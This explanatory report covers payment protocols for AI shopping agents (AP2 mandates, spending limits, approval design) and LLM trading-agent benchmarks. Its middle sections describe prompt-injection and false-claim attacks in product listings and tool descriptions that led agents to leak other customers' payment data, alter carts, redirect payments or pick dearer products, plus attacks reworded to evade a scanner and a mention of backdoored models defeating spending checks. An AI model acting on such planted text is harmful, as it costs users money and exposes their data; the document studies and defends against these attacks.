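If the user will not be there at checkout, they sign before the agent has a final cart:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, and tells the user what it expects to buy.
2. The trusted surface shows the user the conditions. The user approves them, the trusted surface signs both mandates, and the user leaves.
3. Later, the agent builds a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
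4. The agent drafts closed mandates that contain the hash of the checkout and signs them with its own cryptographic key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks that the payment meets the user's conditions and returns a token.
6. The agent sends the token and the open and closed Checkout Mandates to the merchant, which checks that the cart meets the user's conditions and starts the payment.
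7. The processor checks the token and processes the payment, and both receipts follow as before.

The open mandates identify the agent's key, so a thief can't use stolen mandates without that key. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of its open mandate, so nobody can pair it with looser conditions. The agent shows each company only the conditions that company needs to check. If the user approved five shops, for example, each shop can see its own name without seeing the other four.

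If a merchant or credential provider cannot tell whether a purchase meets a condition, it returns an "unresolved constraint" error. The agent can then ask the user to come back and approve the final cart.

### Writing the espresso order as conditions

Suppose the user finds two suitable espresso machines on Monday, A and B, but both cost slightly too much. The user tells the agent to buy whichever one drops below $300 first, including tax and delivery, and needs it by Friday. The agent could write these conditions:

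| Mandate | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | Two named shops |
| Checkout | Line items | One unit of machine A or machine B |
| Payment | Amount range | At most 29,999 US cents |
| Payment | Allowed payees | The same two shops |
| Payment | Reference | Hash of the open Checkout Mandate |
| Both | Expiry | End of Wednesday |

The next table shows four carts the agent might build on Tuesday, with 8% tax on the products.

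| Cart | Total | Merchant's check | Credential provider's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A for $259, Thursday delivery for $18 | $297.72 | Pass | Pass |
| Machine B for $279, free Thursday delivery | $301.32 | Pass | Fail |
| Machine A for $259 and an $8 cleaning kit, free Thursday delivery | $288.36 | Fail | Pass |
| Machine A for $259, free delivery next Monday | $279.72 | Pass | Pass |

The first cart meets every condition and arrives on time. The second contains an approved machine, but the total is $1.33 over the maximum, so the credential provider doesn't issue a token. The third is within the price limit, but the merchant must refuse it because the user did not approve a cleaning kit. The same rule would block an extended warranty that a shop added to the cart as a separate item.

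Checking the products in a cart can be harder if the user has approved more than one item. Suppose the user wants one machine that can be A or B and another that must be B. A cart with one A and one B is valid, but a program that matched B to the first request would have only A left for the second and could wrongly reject the cart. AP2 suggests a maximum-flow algorithm, a standard method that finds a valid way to match products to requests whenever one exists.

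The fourth cart passes every check, but the machine arrives three days later than the user wanted. AP2 defines no condition for a delivery date, and its "execution date" condition limits only when the payment happens. An early expiry makes late delivery less likely but can't prevent it. In their security analysis, Aviv and colleagues similarly require companies to enforce the conditions in a mandate but do not assume that those conditions match what the user wants. The agent may have drafted them badly, or somebody may have manipulated the agent before the user signed.

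Developers can add their own conditions, such as a delivery deadline, but if a merchant's software does not recognise a condition, the merchant must treat it as failed. An agent with a custom deadline could therefore buy on its own only from merchants that support it. The rule protects the user, but it also gives developers a reason to leave out conditions that few merchants support.

The product list causes a similar difficulty. It contains specific product numbers, so the standard conditions cannot express "any quiet pump machine under $300". The agent has to choose acceptable products before the user signs, and it can't switch to a better machine that goes on sale later. The user could leave out the product list, but then a $270 blender would also meet the conditions. The protocol works well for one example in the AP2 documentation, buying a particular pair of shoes when the price drops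 below $100. In another example, the user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, but no standard condition covers seat location.

AP2's rules require the price limit to be a whole number of cents, but the short example beside them gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company writes 29,999 to mean cents and another reads it as dollars, a limit of $299.99 becomes $29,999.

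### Several orders from one permission

An agent could use a single open mandate to order machine A from one shop and machine B from another. AP2 forbids a second attempt until the agent has a signed receipt rejecting the first. Since a manipulated model might ignore this rule, AP2 suggests that ordinary code guard the agent's key and check each closed mandate before signing it. Payment companies may also reject overlapping orders, but AP2 does not require them to.

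Some permissions need to cover several purchases, such as a monthly order of coffee beans. A Payment Mandate can then set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget:

*earlier payments + new payment ≤ budget*

If a mandate has a $240 budget and $200 has already been spent, a $45 order would fail. But the budget check counts only payments under that mandate. If a user signs a $240 mandate for coffee and a $300 mandate for an espresso machine, neither contains a condition that limits combined spending to $400. Kasbah's users overspent in much the same way in 1996.

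AP2 advises developers to show users their active mandates, notify them of purchases and keep mandates short-lived. The sample mandates expire after an hour, which would be too short for an agent that has to wait several days for a price to drop.

### Who vouches for the user

AP2 gives merchants two reasons to believe that a signature represents the user's approval. In the "user credential" arrangement, a trusted organisation such as a bank issues the user a digital credential in advance, and a wallet app uses it to sign the mandates. The merchant trusts the issuer to ensure that the wallet obtains proper consent. The same credential works with many agents, even if the merchant has never heard of the companies behind them.

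In the "trusted agent provider" arrangement, the company that runs the agent signs with its own key after the user approves the terms in its app. The signature is the company's assurance that the user agreed. If the user later denies agreeing, much of the evidence comes from the company whose agent placed the order. This arrangement is easier to set up, but every merchant has to decide which agent companies to trust. AP2 requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing the key, because an agent with access could approve its own purchases.

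In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the hash from the stored checkout, then check that both mandates match it and that the receipts refer to those mandates. For the late espresso machine, the record would show that the cart had Monday delivery and that the user's signed conditions included no deadline. It would not contain the conversation in which the user mentioned Friday. The evidence could therefore help the merchant more than the user, although AP2 does not determine who bears the loss.

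Nobody seems to have tested this evidence in many real disputes. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to study, so they built their own.

### Other ways to check an agent

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account with another. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes how a shop could use it for agents. The user logs in to the shop and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The shop then issues the agent a time-limited access token and checks the token's scopes on every request. The guide rates browsing and editing a cart as low risk, reading past orders as medium risk, and completing a purchase or starting a return as high risk.

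A scope covers a type of action, not a particular purchase. An agent with permission to check out could order a $20 bag of coffee or a $2,000 espresso machine, unless the shop adds a limit. The token also gives the payment provider no evidence that the user wanted the purchase it made.

Merchants need a separate way to check an agent's identity. Mastercard points them to Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that identifies agents by cryptographic signature. Many shops block bots, which also stops agents. With Web Bot Auth, a merchant could admit agents it recognises and still block unknown programs. The signature does not show whether the user wanted a particular purchase.

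Mastercard's Verifiable Intent concerns the user's instructions. In a guide, Mastercard lists it among several systems that are live or close to becoming standards. In the guide's sample checkout, the shop receives a purchase intent registered with Mastercard and compares it with the cart before taking payment. The intent includes the products, merchants, total, expiry time and a short summary of the user's instructions. The agent writes the summary, so if it has misunderstood the user, the summary may repeat the mistake. Like AP2, the sample has no separate field for a delivery deadline.

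A spending limit outside the model can be enforced without establishing what the user wanted. A bank, a wallet or the agent's application refuses any payment above a set amount, whatever the model outputs. The maximum amount on an ACP payment token is one example. The limit protects the user even if somebody has deceived the agent, and the shop doesn't have to support any new protocol.

The software does have to count payments in progress. Suppose the limit is $300 and an agent sends two $180 orders at the same moment. If the program compares each one only with completed payments, it approves both, and the user spends $360. A safer rule sets money aside before sending an order and releases it if the order fails:

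*completed payments + money set aside + new order ≤ limit*

The table compares what these methods establish and one mistake that each could miss.

| Method | What it establishes | Who can check it | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope | The customer lets this agent place orders | The shop | A machine that costs far too much |
| Web Bot Auth | Which agent sent the request | The shop | An order the user never wanted |
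| Mastercard's intent check | The cart matches the registered intent | The shop | An instruction the agent recorded wrongly |
| AP2 Checkout Mandate | The user approved this cart or its conditions | The shop | A late delivery that no condition rules out |
| AP2 Payment Mandate | The user approved this payment or its conditions | The credential provider, card network and processor | An unsuitable machine at an acceptable price |
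| Spending limit | The loss cannot exceed a set amount | Whoever enforces the limit | Any unwanted product below the limit |

A shop can combine several of these methods. When a user is present and buying one $300 machine, a spending limit and a clear final screen probably prevent most of the harm that mandates would. Mandates are more useful to shops and payment companies, which otherwise have little evidence of what the user approved, especially when the user is away.

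### How often to ask

An agent could avoid many mistakes by asking the user to approve every purchase, but a user who sees dozens of approval screens a month may start approving them without reading. If the user instead gives the agent broad authority, such as a $1,000 budget at 50 shops for a year, a mistake could cost much more before anyone notices.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the idea of a manager's "span of control", the number of workers one person can supervise well, to AI agents. They ask how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They argue that the right amount of oversight depends on the task, so a single approval rule is unlikely to suit every purchase.

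A simple calculation shows why asking less often could catch more mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a month and two are wrong. If it asks about all 40 and the user reads 30% of the screens carefully, the user catches 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 mistakes a month on average. Now suppose the agent asks only about the eight riskiest purchases, which include 60% of the mistakes, and the user reads 90% of those screens. The user then catches 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.08. In general, asking selectively catches more mistakes if:

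*share of mistakes that trigger a question × share of those screens read > share of screens read when the agent always asks*

With these reading rates, selective approval does better if the riskiest purchases include more than a third of the mistakes. The figures are illustrative, and there seems to be little direct evidence on how carefully people read approval requests for agents' purchases. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiment. Selective approval would do worse if people read every screen carefully, or if most of the agent's mistakes occurred in purchases that looked routine.

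Price alone is a poor measure of a purchase's risk. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible actions, such as financial trades, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. By this standard, an agent may have more reason to ask the user before buying a $90 non-refundable ticket than a $250 espresso machine with free returns. A price threshold also needs a limit on total spending, or an agent could avoid a $50 threshold by splitting a $120 order into three $40 orders.

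Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to recognise when an instruction is within the rules but too ambiguous to follow without asking a person. For example, "under $300" might or might not include tax. This relies on the model's judgment, and the models in the shopping benchmark EComAgentBench differed widely in how often they asked. Fixed rules in the application are more predictable but cover only the problems a developer anticipated.

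For the espresso machine, the application could let the agent buy A or B for less than $300 without asking, but require approval if the machine would arrive after Friday or the shop did not accept returns. AP2 allows a switch to user approval partway through a purchase, but the merchant or the credential provider sends the standard error for this. Neither knows about a deadline that is missing from the mandate, and a merchant has little reason to interrupt a sale, so the agent's own application has to make this check. If a discount lasts two hours and the user is asleep, the agent can either miss it or buy without an answer, so the user needs to decide beforehand which they would prefer.

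## Manipulating an agent before it pays

A signed mandate records what the user approved, but not how the agent came to propose it. Before anyone signs, the agent has read product listings, tool results and perhaps messages from a merchant's agent, most of them written by strangers. Suppose a seller's listing falsely claims that a cheaper espresso machine is no longer available. If the agent believes this and puts the seller's $290 machine in the cart, the merchant will sign the checkout, the user may well approve it, and every hash will match. Signatures can show whether anyone changed the cart afterwards, but not whether it suited the user.

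Tool results and messages from other agents can mislead an agent. A tool's description may misstate what the tool does, and a merchant's agent may send claims or instructions that serve the merchant. In Magentic Marketplace, injected text often led weaker models to send all their payments to a dishonest business.

### Two tests of AP2 shopping agents

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested a shopping agent built on AP2 version 0.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its only task was to find outdoor basketball shoes, and it ran ten trials in each of three conditions. With ordinary listings, the agent ranked suitable products first. When one listing contained an injected instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. In the third condition, a dishonest user tried to obtain other customers' data,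 and the agent exposed some in two trials.

Two leaks in ten trials are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. The ranking test also ended before any purchase was completed, so it did not measure how many users would have noticed the odd recommendation.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a larger test on version 0.2, using one of Google's sample shopping agents without changes. The tests assume an honest user and a dishonest merchant. The merchant controls the text and order of its listings and the contents of any cart it signs, but not the user's request, the wallet or the model. The merchant's text can cause three kinds of harm.

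| What the merchant's text corrupts | Model | Trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The credential lookup: the agent requests another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| The cart: it contains an extra item or a changed price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42–69% |
| The choice: a false claim leads the agent to a dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63–81% |

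The credential and cart figures come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers reworded their attacks to make them work better. In the first round, the rates were 32% and 14%. The table therefore shows what a persistent attacker could achieve against these small, cheap models, but it is weak evidence of how well an average dishonest listing would work.

### False claims work where instructions fail

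Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, such as those in the attacks on the credential lookup and the cart, but a false claim about stock contains no instructions. Louck and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed injected instructions to promote a product in 7 of 90 trials but acted on false claims in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is approximate.

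False claims succeeded against 17 Google models 23.3% to 73.3% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models were no safer. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack succeeded 61.9% of the time once the limit on reply length was raised. The original limit had cut off its replies before they named a product, so it had seemed to resist completely. The attack succeeded 41.1% of the time against GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% against Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the merchant, suggest a third product or decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

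An agent is not obviously malfunctioning when it believes a seller's claim about stock, since most such claims are true and human shoppers rely on them too. This attack is closer to false advertising than to hacking. But an agent can check a claim more easily than a person can, and here the supposedly unavailable product was still on display.

Manipulative text also worked better in tests when the assistant retrieved it than when it was entered in the chat. This matters for shopping agents, which retrieve nearly all their product information. When the researchers pasted a false claim into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, it recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same claim from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. It never did so in twelve trials with a page that lacked the claim. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s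 GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which resisted injections typed into the chat better than those that came through tools and outside content.

### How far AP2 limits the damage

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it relies on limiting what a deceived agent can do. The agent may still choose a bad product, but the conditions in the mandate are meant to keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded". For the espresso order in the previous section, even a completely compromised agent could spend no more than $299.99, at one of two shops, on one of two machines.

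Such a bound exists only if somebody fills in the conditions. Google supplies two sample agents with version 0.2. Louck and colleagues found that the one for purchases with the user present leaves the conditions empty, and the accompanying software finds no violations in an empty list. The sample for purchases without the user sets a maximum amount and a list of allowed payees. The researchers applied these two conditions to manipulated purchases from tests of 27 models:

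| Manipulation | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another merchant | 634 | The payee list rejects all |
| Price raised above the listing | 534 | A maximum set at the listed price rejects all |
| Unrequested extra, same total | 597 | The maximum accepts all |
| Dearer product promoted | 567 | A tight maximum rejects all, but a generous one can let them through |

Leaving the conditions empty is less risky when the user is present, because the user sees the final cart and can refuse it. The user is likely to catch a wrong payee or an unwanted cleaning kit, but much less likely to notice a manipulated choice, since the screen shows a real product at its correct price and may not mention the cheaper one that the agent passed over.

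Someone can also manipulate the conditions a payment is checked against. In one demonstration, Aviv and colleagues had a user ask for a camera costing at most $50. The agent drafted a mandate that allowed $80 and named no payee, and the user approved it because the extra $30 looked like a margin for checkout costs. A later charge of $80 for the same camera passed every check. The researchers propose letting the agent take prices from a merchant's text but never raise the limit because of it. They also want ordinary code to compare the mandate with the user's stated limit, and the approval screen to show the exact maximum and whether the payee is restricted.

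No mandate covers data that the agent discloses before there is a cart. In Google's sample, the agent looks up the user's payment methods before any mandate exists, so there are no conditions to check. AP2 has a rule against the theft of payment credentials, but it applies to misuse after their release. Louck and colleagues' test leaked a card's label, such as its brand and last four digits, which breached the user's privacy but did not by itself let anyone spend the money. The researchers reported the leak to Google, which accepted it as a moderate bug and had begun work on a fix when they wrote the paper.

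### Checking the cart against the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). Its main checks do not try to judge whether a merchant's text is honest. They compare records instead:

1. When the agent looks up payment methods, it supplies a session number and cannot name a customer. The credential provider works out who is logged in and returns a single-use token tied to the cart and the merchant.
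2. The software saves each listing when the agent displays it. Every product and price in the signed cart must match the saved version, the lines must add up to the total, and the payment must go to the merchant that displayed the product.
3. If the user has set no budget and the cart contains a dearer product than the cheapest suitable one, the software asks the user to confirm.

In the researchers' tests, the cart checks rejected all seven types of altered cart and no honest ones. But they accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had swayed the agent, because each cart contained a real product at its listed price. The spending rule flagged all 68 because every promoted product cost more than the alternative. It would not flag an inferior machine promoted at the same price.

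The spending rule can interrupt honest purchases. The researchers tested it on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right answer. It required confirmation for all 16 requests that had no budget and for none of the eight that had one. The researchers therefore recommend stating a budget, which removes the interruptions but also the protection below that amount. If the user has allowed $300, the software will not ask for confirmation when a false claim leads the agent to choose a $290 machine instead of a $200 one.

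A-VIP takes roughly 20 milliseconds of processor time for a typical purchase and needs no extra calls to a language model. It also includes a text scanner, which performed much worse than the record checks. The scanner wrongly flagged 12% of honest text in a varied sample. When the researchers had other models repeatedly reword the attacks to get past it, 79% of the instructions to alter the cart and 17% of those aimed at the credential lookup got through. The researchers therefore treat the scanner as a secondary aid.

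### Weak points across the whole purchase

A purchase under AP2 can go wrong in many places besides the listing. Aviv and colleagues analysed version 0.2 by dividing a transaction into five phases: preparing identities and keys, assembling the cart, authorising the mandates, checking and using them, and keeping records for disputes. They also considered five ways a company might build the system. In the simplest, the shopper and the merchant each have a single agent. The other four designs give each side its own MCP server, split each agent into several sub-agents, put a marketplace in front of many sellers, or have both sides use the same MCP server.

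They found 48 threats, and eight of them rate as high risk in at least one of these designs.

| Family | Threats | What goes wrong | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 10 | The mandate differs from what the user wanted | Misleading context before signing; altered tool arguments |
| Authority spoofing | 9 | The system credits an action to the wrong party | A shared service mistakes one role for another |
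| Supply chain and trust | 13 | The system relies on the wrong software or partner | Drifting sub-agent instructions; fallback to an older protocol version; confusion between similar tools |
| State binding | 9 | A permission applies under conditions the user did not approve | Unsigned data about fraud risk |
| Accountability | 7 | Records hide who was responsible | A payment service mixes up its merchants' data |

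The scores combine a standard measure of technical severity with ten factors specific to agents, such as tool use and autonomy. Each factor counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, so both parts run from 0 to 10:

*score = 0.97 × (technical severity + sum of agent factors) ÷ 2*

The multiplier is 0.97 because the evidence comes from demonstrations, not from attacks on working services. Misleading context before signing has part scores of 8.3 and 6.5, which gives 7.2, just above the 7.0 threshold for a high rating. The system's design can change the result. Reusing a mandate scores 6.3 with one agent but 6.7 with several, because several agents can use the same permission at once.

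Eight outside experts applied the same method to a sample of threats and matched the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, which is evidence that the scoring is consistent. This agreement does not show how often anyone would carry out these attacks, and the scores assume that a company has no defences in place.

Aviv and colleagues had no public deployment to test, so they built a testbed that covers all five designs. Their five demonstrations on it included all eight high-rated threats. They also wrote a scanner that looks for weaknesses in a company's code and test system, and it found 14 of the 18 threats in their evaluation. The main uncertainty is whether real payment companies would make the mistakes built into the testbed. A careful company could avoid several, for instance by accepting fraud data only with a valid signature and refusing to fall back to version 0.1.

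Similar problems exist outside testbeds. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) documents 33 structural weaknesses in three production platforms. One weakness let a service's description redirect a user's payment, and the transaction still produced valid signatures and a normal-looking record. Several widely used models followed the false description, but Claude 3 Haiku, a small and much older model, refused.

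### Classes of attack beyond AP2

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 papers, protocol documents, incident reports and other sources on agents that handle money. It focuses on cryptocurrency and online services, where transfers are often irreversible. It groups the risks under agent integrity, transaction authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. It also describes 12 classes of attack in which a weakness in one part of a system causes harm in another.

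| Where the attack starts | Where the harm appears | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text | An unauthorised transaction | Immediate risk |
| False data from a tool | A bad decision | Immediate risk |
| A tool that alters an order | A transaction the agent did not choose | Immediate risk |
| A compromised plug-in | Silently altered transactions | Immediate risk |
| Dishonest evaluators working together | Wrongful release of money held in escrow | Slow, hard to detect |
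| Small errors in a data feed | Growing investment losses | Slow, hard to detect |
| Payments split into small amounts | Evasion of money-laundering checks | Slow, hard to detect |
| Injected text | Misuse of a signing key | Not ranked |
| A model's biases in negotiation | Poor terms | Not ranked |
| Reputations built on fake identities | Coordinated market manipulation | Not ranked |
| Hidden behaviour trained into a model | Failed spending checks | Speculative |
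| Gaps in regulation | Money laundering | Speculative |

A user who receives the wrong product may not be able to tell whether the agent was given false data or its order was altered. The two problems need different defences. A second source can expose a false price, but it does not help if the agent chose correctly and a tool then changed the order. Catching that change requires comparing the agent's decision with the final transaction.

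Long-term memory adds a further risk, because a false statement that an agent stores in one session can influence its purchases in later ones, even after the page it came from has disappeared. Mao and colleagues also cite experiments in which a compromised agent's messages led other agents to pass on the same instructions.

They compare defences using judgement, not new measurements. They think filtering incoming text is cheap but may remove useful information, such as news of a market crash. They rate checking each proposed action against fixed rules as the most robust single defence, though it can be too slow for fast trading. Having several models review a decision costs much more and still fails if the models share a weakness.

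### Injection rates on newer models

AI companies' own tests suggest that injected instructions succeed much less often than they did early in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from the system card, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5. As a browser agent, the model resisted the attacks in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 2.8% for its Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

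Even a perfect score on 129 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and these scenarios tested general browsing, not shopping. Attacks are also much more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in February succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% had succeeded, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% within 24 attempts, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently.

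A dishonest seller can try the same deceptive listing on every agent that reads it, with no extra work. If 50,000 agents read the listing and it deceives one in a thousand, 50 users buy the wrong product. A bank or marketplace might notice a pattern across these purchases, although each would look normal by itself.

Training can make a model more resistant to injected instructions, but the model must still use the information it finds. *SecPO* (2026) reports tests of a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained for this resistance. It completed 43 of the benchmark's 60 ordinary tasks, as many as the model without the training, and attacks on it succeeded substantially less often. In one example, the user asked the agent to check the rating of some shoes bought that day and, if it was below 4.0, buy another pair for no more than $100. The agent found a rating of 3.2 and bought a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49.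 An agent that ignored everything in its tool results could not have done this. But if the shop had invented the 4.4 rating, the agent could have bought a bad pair of shoes without following any injected instruction.

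## Trading in financial markets

In September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to millions of customers, who choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Roberts reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). An account's return is weak evidence of how well its agent chose, because shares can rise after a careless purchase or fall after a careful one. This makes shares harder to judge than a purchase such as an espresso machine, which a buyer can usually assess once it arrives.

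### One trading decision

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, introduces rta-bench-1, a test that replays past US stock markets and records every step an agent takes. The agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to 10 of 56 large stocks. It makes a decision after every fifth trading day:

1. After the market closes, the software writes a prompt. It covers the state of the market, the agent's cash and holdings, and each stock's recent returns, technical indicators and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours.
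2. The model replies with a list of orders, such as buying a stock until it makes up 8% of the account. An empty list leaves the portfolio as it is.
3. The software fills each order at the next day's opening price and deducts trading costs.
4. The new holdings and cash balance go into the next prompt.

The cost of a trade, as a share of its value, is:

*cost = 0.05% + 0.1 × overnight price gap + daily volatility × √(order size ÷ average daily volume)*

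Suppose the agent orders $8,000 of a stock that closes at $200 and opens at $202. The gap is 1%, so the first two terms come to 0.15%, or $12. If the stock typically moves 2% a day and investors trade $8 billion of it, the last term adds 16 cents. The overnight rise costs the agent more than the fees do, since $8,000 now buys about 1% fewer shares than at the closing price in the prompt.

### Exposure and alpha

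An agent can earn money because it chose well or because it held shares while most shares were rising. To separate the two, Wang fits this equation to each account's daily returns:

*R − T = α + b₁ × (SPY − T) + b₂ × (small − SPY) + b₃ × (Nasdaq − SPY) + b₄ × (winners − losers) + error*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R − T | The account's return minus the return on Treasury bills, a nearly riskless investment |
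| SPY − T | The return on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, minus the return on Treasury bills |
| small − SPY | How much smaller companies beat the S&P 500 |
| Nasdaq − SPY | How much the Nasdaq 100, which leans towards growth companies, beat the S&P 500 |
| winners − losers | How much the stocks that had recently risen most beat those that had done worst |
| b₁ to b₄ | The account's exposures, meaning how strongly it moved with each of these four factors |
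| α | Alpha, the average return left over after the exposures |
| error | The rest of that day's return |

Suppose Treasury bills return 4% in a year and the S&P 500 returns 12%. An account with half its money in an index fund and half in bills returns 8%. Its market exposure, b₁, is 0.5, which accounts for 0.5 × (12% − 4%) = 4%. The bill rate accounts for the other 4%, leaving an alpha of zero. An agent that traded frequently but had the same exposure and the same 8% return would also have an alpha of zero, and its owner could have earned as much by holding the index fund and bills.

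### What the agents earned

Wang ran six models through a rising market (January to November 2026), a falling one (2022), and a crash followed by a rebound (2020). In "blind" runs, the software replaced company names and dates with codes. The table gives average returns in those runs, along with the returns of a simple rule that follows price trends.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
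| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

All six models beat the market in 2022, but they held an average of only 44% of their accounts in stocks, so they avoided most of the fall. The same caution hurt them in 2026. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

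None of the 91 runs, blind or named, had a statistically significant alpha, but a year of daily returns is too short to detect any but a large one. The typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% to reach significance. The average alpha over all runs, a more informative measure, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which leaves almost no room for a positive average. Wang also split each run's return into parts and added up their absolute sizes. In the median run, exposures made up 78% of that total.

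To test the agents' individual trades for skill, Wang took their 9,101 purchases and sales and repeatedly swapped each stock for a random one from the same sector on the same day. An agent without skill would land at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the agents landed at the 54th. The stocks they sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five trading days.

The five models that traded regularly all preferred stocks with favourable headlines. When Wang removed the headlines in tests of two models, returns changed by an average of only −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7. That interval is wide enough that the headlines could still have provided a modest benefit.

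Luck also makes it hard to rank the models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

### News that arrives too early

A backtest (a test on past data) can accidentally give an agent information from the future. Wang demonstrates this with a rule that needs no language model. The rule buys a stock and holds it for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook. After a miss or a lowered outlook, it sells the stock short (a bet that the price will fall).

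Suppose a stock closes at $100 at 4 p.m. Five minutes later the company reports strong earnings, and the next day the stock opens at $104 and closes at $103.90. If the software matches headlines to prices by date, the rule buys at $100, before the news came out, and gains 3.9%. If it matches them by publication time, the rule buys at $104 and loses about 0.1%.

The same mistake decides whether the rule makes money on the 2026 data. The results are in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

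| How the software matches news to prices | Trades | Return per trade | Return on headlines published after the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| By date, trading from close to close | 444 | +32.0 | +103.0 |
| By publication time, trading from the next open | 458 | −6.7 | −8.3 |

Trades on the evening headlines earned more than the total profit. If each of the 178 evening headlines led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the first row lost about 16 basis points each on average.

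Most of the harm comes from the price at which orders fill. When Wang let the language models see evening headlines early but still filled their orders at the next open, their returns did not improve measurably. A backtest that also fills orders at the earlier close uses a price that no real trader could have got.

Software can test for such leaks by replacing every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones. If any earlier prompt changes, it contained information from the future. Wang planted 48 leaks, and this check caught all of them when the chosen days were days when the agent made decisions. When the days were picked at fixed points in the period, the check missed every leak in the 2026 data that lasted a single day.

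Hiding later headlines from a model does not help if it learned during training what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25.

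Yet showing the models real names and dates did not improve their choice of stocks. It mainly made them hold more, which raised their market exposure by 0.21 on average. Memory therefore does not seem to have inflated these results much, although it could in a test with different questions.

### Do stronger models find an edge?

Wang's models were small to mid-size, and each answered a single prompt per decision without tools. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a harder task. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs to rank 3,042 Chinese stocks. Each model could test up to five versions of its program on data from 2022 and 2023. The software then ran each model's final version once on 2024 data and bought the 75 stocks that version ranked highest.

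The researchers ran each model at every reasoning setting it offered, for a total of 38 runs. Thirteen made money, and only one beat the market's 17.1% return. That run, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, returned 18.4% but at one point was down 35.9% from its peak. One narrow win in 38 attempts could easily be luck. The comparison is slightly harsh on the models, since their returns include trading costs and the market figure does not. But their training data probably included information about 2024, which should have helped them if it had any effect.

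GPT-6 Astra earned the highest overall score, which also rewards steadiness and signal quality. The first three versions of its trading program had no rule for when to stay out of the market. After feedback showed losses in both 2022 and 2023, the model added a rule to hold stocks only when the typical stock had risen over both the last five and the last twenty sessions. The rule kept the program out of a 29.6% market fall in early 2024. But the program also stayed in cash on 75% of trading days and captured only 16% of the rebound, so it finished the year up 10.7%.

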